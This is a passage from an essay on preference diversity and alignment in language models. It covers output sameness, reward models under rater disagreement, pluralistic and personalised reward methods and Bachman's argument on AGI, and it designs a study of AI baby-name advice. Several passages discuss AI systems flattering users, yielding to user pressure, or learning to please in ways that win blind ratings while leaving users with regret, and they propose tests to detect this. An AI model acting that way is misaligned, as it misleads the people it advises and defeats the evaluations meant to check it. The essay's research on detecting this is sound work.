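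Jiang and colleagues did not collect people's answers to the same queries, either. When Schaeffer and colleagues asked 15 models for a metaphor about time, 80.5% of the answers included a river, but people have compared time to a river since antiquity. Schaeffer and colleagues tried to collect human answers in a small pilot but gave up because they suspected a language model had written most of them. Other researchers have compared writing by models and people, and *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* cites an estimate that people's plots are seven to nine times as diverse as models' plots.

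Simple measures can also reduce the sameness. Asking a model to write as a poet known for startling images made the wording of its metaphors more varied and its most common idea less dominant, but did not clearly increase the number of distinct ideas. *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* found that banning overused character names mostly led models to overuse others. In a better method, the model wrote a story with blanks for the names and proposed several sets of names, and software then chose a set, favouring names it had seldom used before. The probability that two characters drawn at random shared a name fell from 7.3% to 0.4%. The models could evidently produce other names, but they had no record of what they had already suggested, whereas a naming consultant remembers earlier suggestions and can avoid repeating them with other couples.

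### How reward models do when raters disagree

Jiang and colleagues also had 25 people judge each item, which showed where raters disagreed. They collected 18,750 ratings of single answers and 12,500 comparisons between two answers, and compared the averages with scores from language models, six leading reward models, and four models acting as judges. The models' scores followed human ratings less closely when people disagreed about an answer or found the alternatives about equally good. Schaeffer and colleagues did not examine this finding.

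Part of the drop would occur even with a perfect reward model, because average ratings contain random error. If individual ratings of an answer have a standard deviation of 1, the average of 25 ratings has a random error of about 0.2. If the answers' true averages have a standard deviation of 0.6, a perfect reward model would have a correlation of 0.95 with the observed averages. Among answers of similar quality, whose true averages have a standard deviation of only 0.2, its correlation would be 0.71. A drop in correlation is therefore weak evidence that reward models are bad at contested questions.

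The way developers use the scores is more worrying. Jiang and colleagues point out that reward models give different scores to answers that people on average like equally, and training then favours one for no good reason. For a question like "Ruth or Isla?", a trivial difference in score could determine which answer a model gives everyone who asks.

### Keeping several values in view, or adapting to one person

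Researchers have proposed several ways to preserve disagreement. A system can present the range of reasonable answers, adopt whichever outlook the user asks for, or give each answer as often as people in some population do. *Distributional Alignment of LLMs and Its Generalization Properties* (2026) takes the last approach and trains on data about how people's values are distributed. Work on the subject is growing quickly, and *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026) lists at least eight methods from 2026 alone. But *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem* (2026) argues that companies have reason to prefer a single coherent set of answers because it makes a product more consistent and easier to scale.

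Vishwarupe, Shadbolt and Jirotka (2026), in *From Sycophantic Consensus to Pluralistic Repair*, think that combining preferences is not enough, even when developers do it well. They want systems to acknowledge the limits of their perspective, point out conflicts between values, and change position for good reasons instead of under pressure from the user. This comes closer to what the parents need. An adviser that behaved this way would tell the mother that it had heard only her side and that honesty and kindness conflict here, and it would not back down just because she was annoyed.

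Other methods adapt the reward model to one person. *Reward Basis Decomposition for Interpreting Preference Heterogeneity* (2026) adds an individual adjustment to the weights that all users share. In the earlier example, Ruth had 9 points for family connection and 4 for freshness, and Isla had 2 and 9. Suppose the weight on family connection is 0.4 for the population, 0.7 for the father and 0.2 for the mother, with the rest on freshness.

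| Whose weights | Ruth | Isla |
|---|---|---|
| Population | 6.0 | 6.2 |
| Father | 7.5 | 4.1 |
| Mother | 5.0 | 7.6 |

Under the population's weights, Isla comes out narrowly ahead, but the result doesn't show how strongly the father feels. Each parent's own weights do show this, but they only express the disagreement in numbers. A system that adapts to its user would recommend Ruth to the father and Isla to the mother.

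*Reward Basis Decomposition* checks that such adjustments reflect the individual by comparing each user's own weights with those of another user chosen at random. If the other user's weights predict the user's choices equally well, the system has not learned anything personal. *Personalized RewardBench* (2026) tested reward models on individual preferences about art, lifestyle and society, and found that larger models were not always better. Giving a model a profile of the user helped some underlying models but not others. So a profile contains useful information, but developers do not yet have a reliable way to use it.

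### Whether AGI should cover only tasks with agreed standards

The mathematician David Bachman, writing as profbachman in *Why AGI is impossible*, concludes that some tasks will always be out of reach. His argument is about the training signal:

1. Models get much of their ability from reinforcement learning, which needs consistent rewards.
2. Rewards are consistent only where professionals agree on what good work is, as they do in programming, mathematics and, for the most part, medical diagnosis.
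3. In fields without such agreement, such as fine art, a model learns to produce the average.
4. AI will therefore never handle every human task well, and a useful definition of AGI should include only tasks on which professionals agree.

He accepts that average work can be very disruptive, since the average writer is better than a great many people. He thinks hiring people to rate samples might raise a model's writing from a C to a B, but that an A+ would be very hard to reach with current training methods.

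The third step is too simple. When 60% of raters prefer Isla, a system that maximises the score produces Isla every time, not an average of Isla and Ruth. The result may be just as bland, so Bachman's worry still applies in a different form. The second step has a more serious problem, because rewards may look inconsistent only because the system lacks context. If the raters who chose Ruth were all thinking of a family in mourning, and those who chose Isla were not, a system that knew about the mourning would receive a consistent signal. More context could remove many disagreements that now look like noise, but not all of them, since two people with the same information may still want different things.

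Professionals also agree on more than the example of fine art suggests. Two critics may disagree about which of two novels deserves a prize and still reject the same hundred manuscripts. Consultants who advise on names may have different tastes, but they would presumably agree that one who never asks about the family is doing the job badly.

Bachman's proposal about the definition does not depend on his prediction. A milestone is useful only if people can tell when someone has reached it, and a shared standard makes that easier. The reply is that people constantly judge one another on tasks that have no shared standard. Juries award prizes for novels, art schools mark paintings, patients decide whether a therapist has helped them, and scientists assess each other's taste in research problems. People don't usually exclude these abilities from human intelligence because the judges disagree.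 Instead, they use several judges, ask for reasons, and look at how earlier decisions turned out.

AGI could reasonably be defined to exclude all such tasks, but then the parents could hear that it had arrived and still know very little about whether to ask it for help.

### A test for the naming case

People could test an AI system's advice on children's names with the same methods they use to test one another. A good test would compare the system with the advisers parents already have. It would need to measure both which advice parents like best on first reading and which advice serves them best, because the two may differ.

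The first part is a blind comparison. Researchers recruit 300 couples, from more than one culture, who are expecting a baby and cannot decide between two names. Each couple has three advisers: a friend they have chosen, a professional consultant and an AI system. Each adviser can ask each parent ten written questions. The researchers pass on all the questions in mixed order and show each adviser only the answers to its own, which tests whether the adviser notices that a fact is missing. The adviser then writes what each name would express for this couple and suggests what they should do next, such as choosing one of the names, combining them or discussing something first.

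An editor makes the replies similar in length and style before the parents read them separately. The friend may still mention something only a friend would know, so the parents also guess who wrote each reply. If they guess correctly much more than a third of the time, the comparison was not really blind.

There should be a fourth reply, written for a different couple, with only the names changed. Vague remarks about love and family can seem accurate to almost anyone. If parents say that 80% of the interpretations written for them are true of them, but say the same of 60% of the borrowed ones, most of that apparent insight would fit any family. This is the same check as comparing a user's weights with a stranger's.

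The parents should write down their reasons for and against each name before they see any advice, and then explain their ratings. They will probably find an interpretation accurate even if it only repeats what they wrote. It is better evidence of judgement if the mother writes that the reply made her realise she wanted her own mother to have a place in the child's life. The explanations also help to reveal flattery, since a person might give the same high rating because "it understood why I was hurt" or because "it agreed with me".

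Researchers should decide the AI system's instructions beforehand and present the names in both orders. When Blumer and colleagues asked Gemini 2.5 Flash which of two names it would "put first", it overwhelmingly chose the alphabetically first one, which here would be Isla.

With 300 couples each giving a joint preference between the consultant and the AI system, an even split would have a margin of error of about six percentage points, which is small enough to detect a clear advantage but not a slight one.

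The second part follows up on what happens, using different couples because parents who have read several replies cannot tell which one influenced them. Researchers assign each couple at random to a friend, a consultant, an AI system or no adviser. A year later, they ask each parent separately whether they would choose the same name again, how they explain it to other people, and whether the advice still seems right. Most parents grow fond of the name they chose, so high satisfaction in one group would mean little by itself. Researchers need to compare the groups with each other, and comparing them with the couples who had no adviser shows whether advice helps at all.

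This part would be expensive. If 10% of parents regret the name with either kind of adviser, researchers need about 450 couples in each group to have an 80% chance of showing that the AI system raises the regret rate by less than five percentage points. Four groups would require 1,800 couples. A year is also too short to learn what the daughter will think of her name at fifteen.

The blind comparison measures interpreting, and the follow-up measures advising. Listing names is too easy to need this kind of test. Neither measures choosing a name as one's own, because the parents do that in every group.

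The pattern of results would matter more than any single score. If the AI system matched the consultant but lost to the friend, it would probably be because the friend knew the family better, an advantage the consultant also lacked. Losing to the consultant after the same number of questions would be evidence of worse judgement. The system would probably have learned to please parents if it won the blind comparison but left more of them with regrets a year later.

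Developers could spoil the blind comparison by training a model on the parents' ratings, so each round should use new couples and keep their replies private. The follow-up would be harder to exploit, because each attempt to learn from it would take a year.
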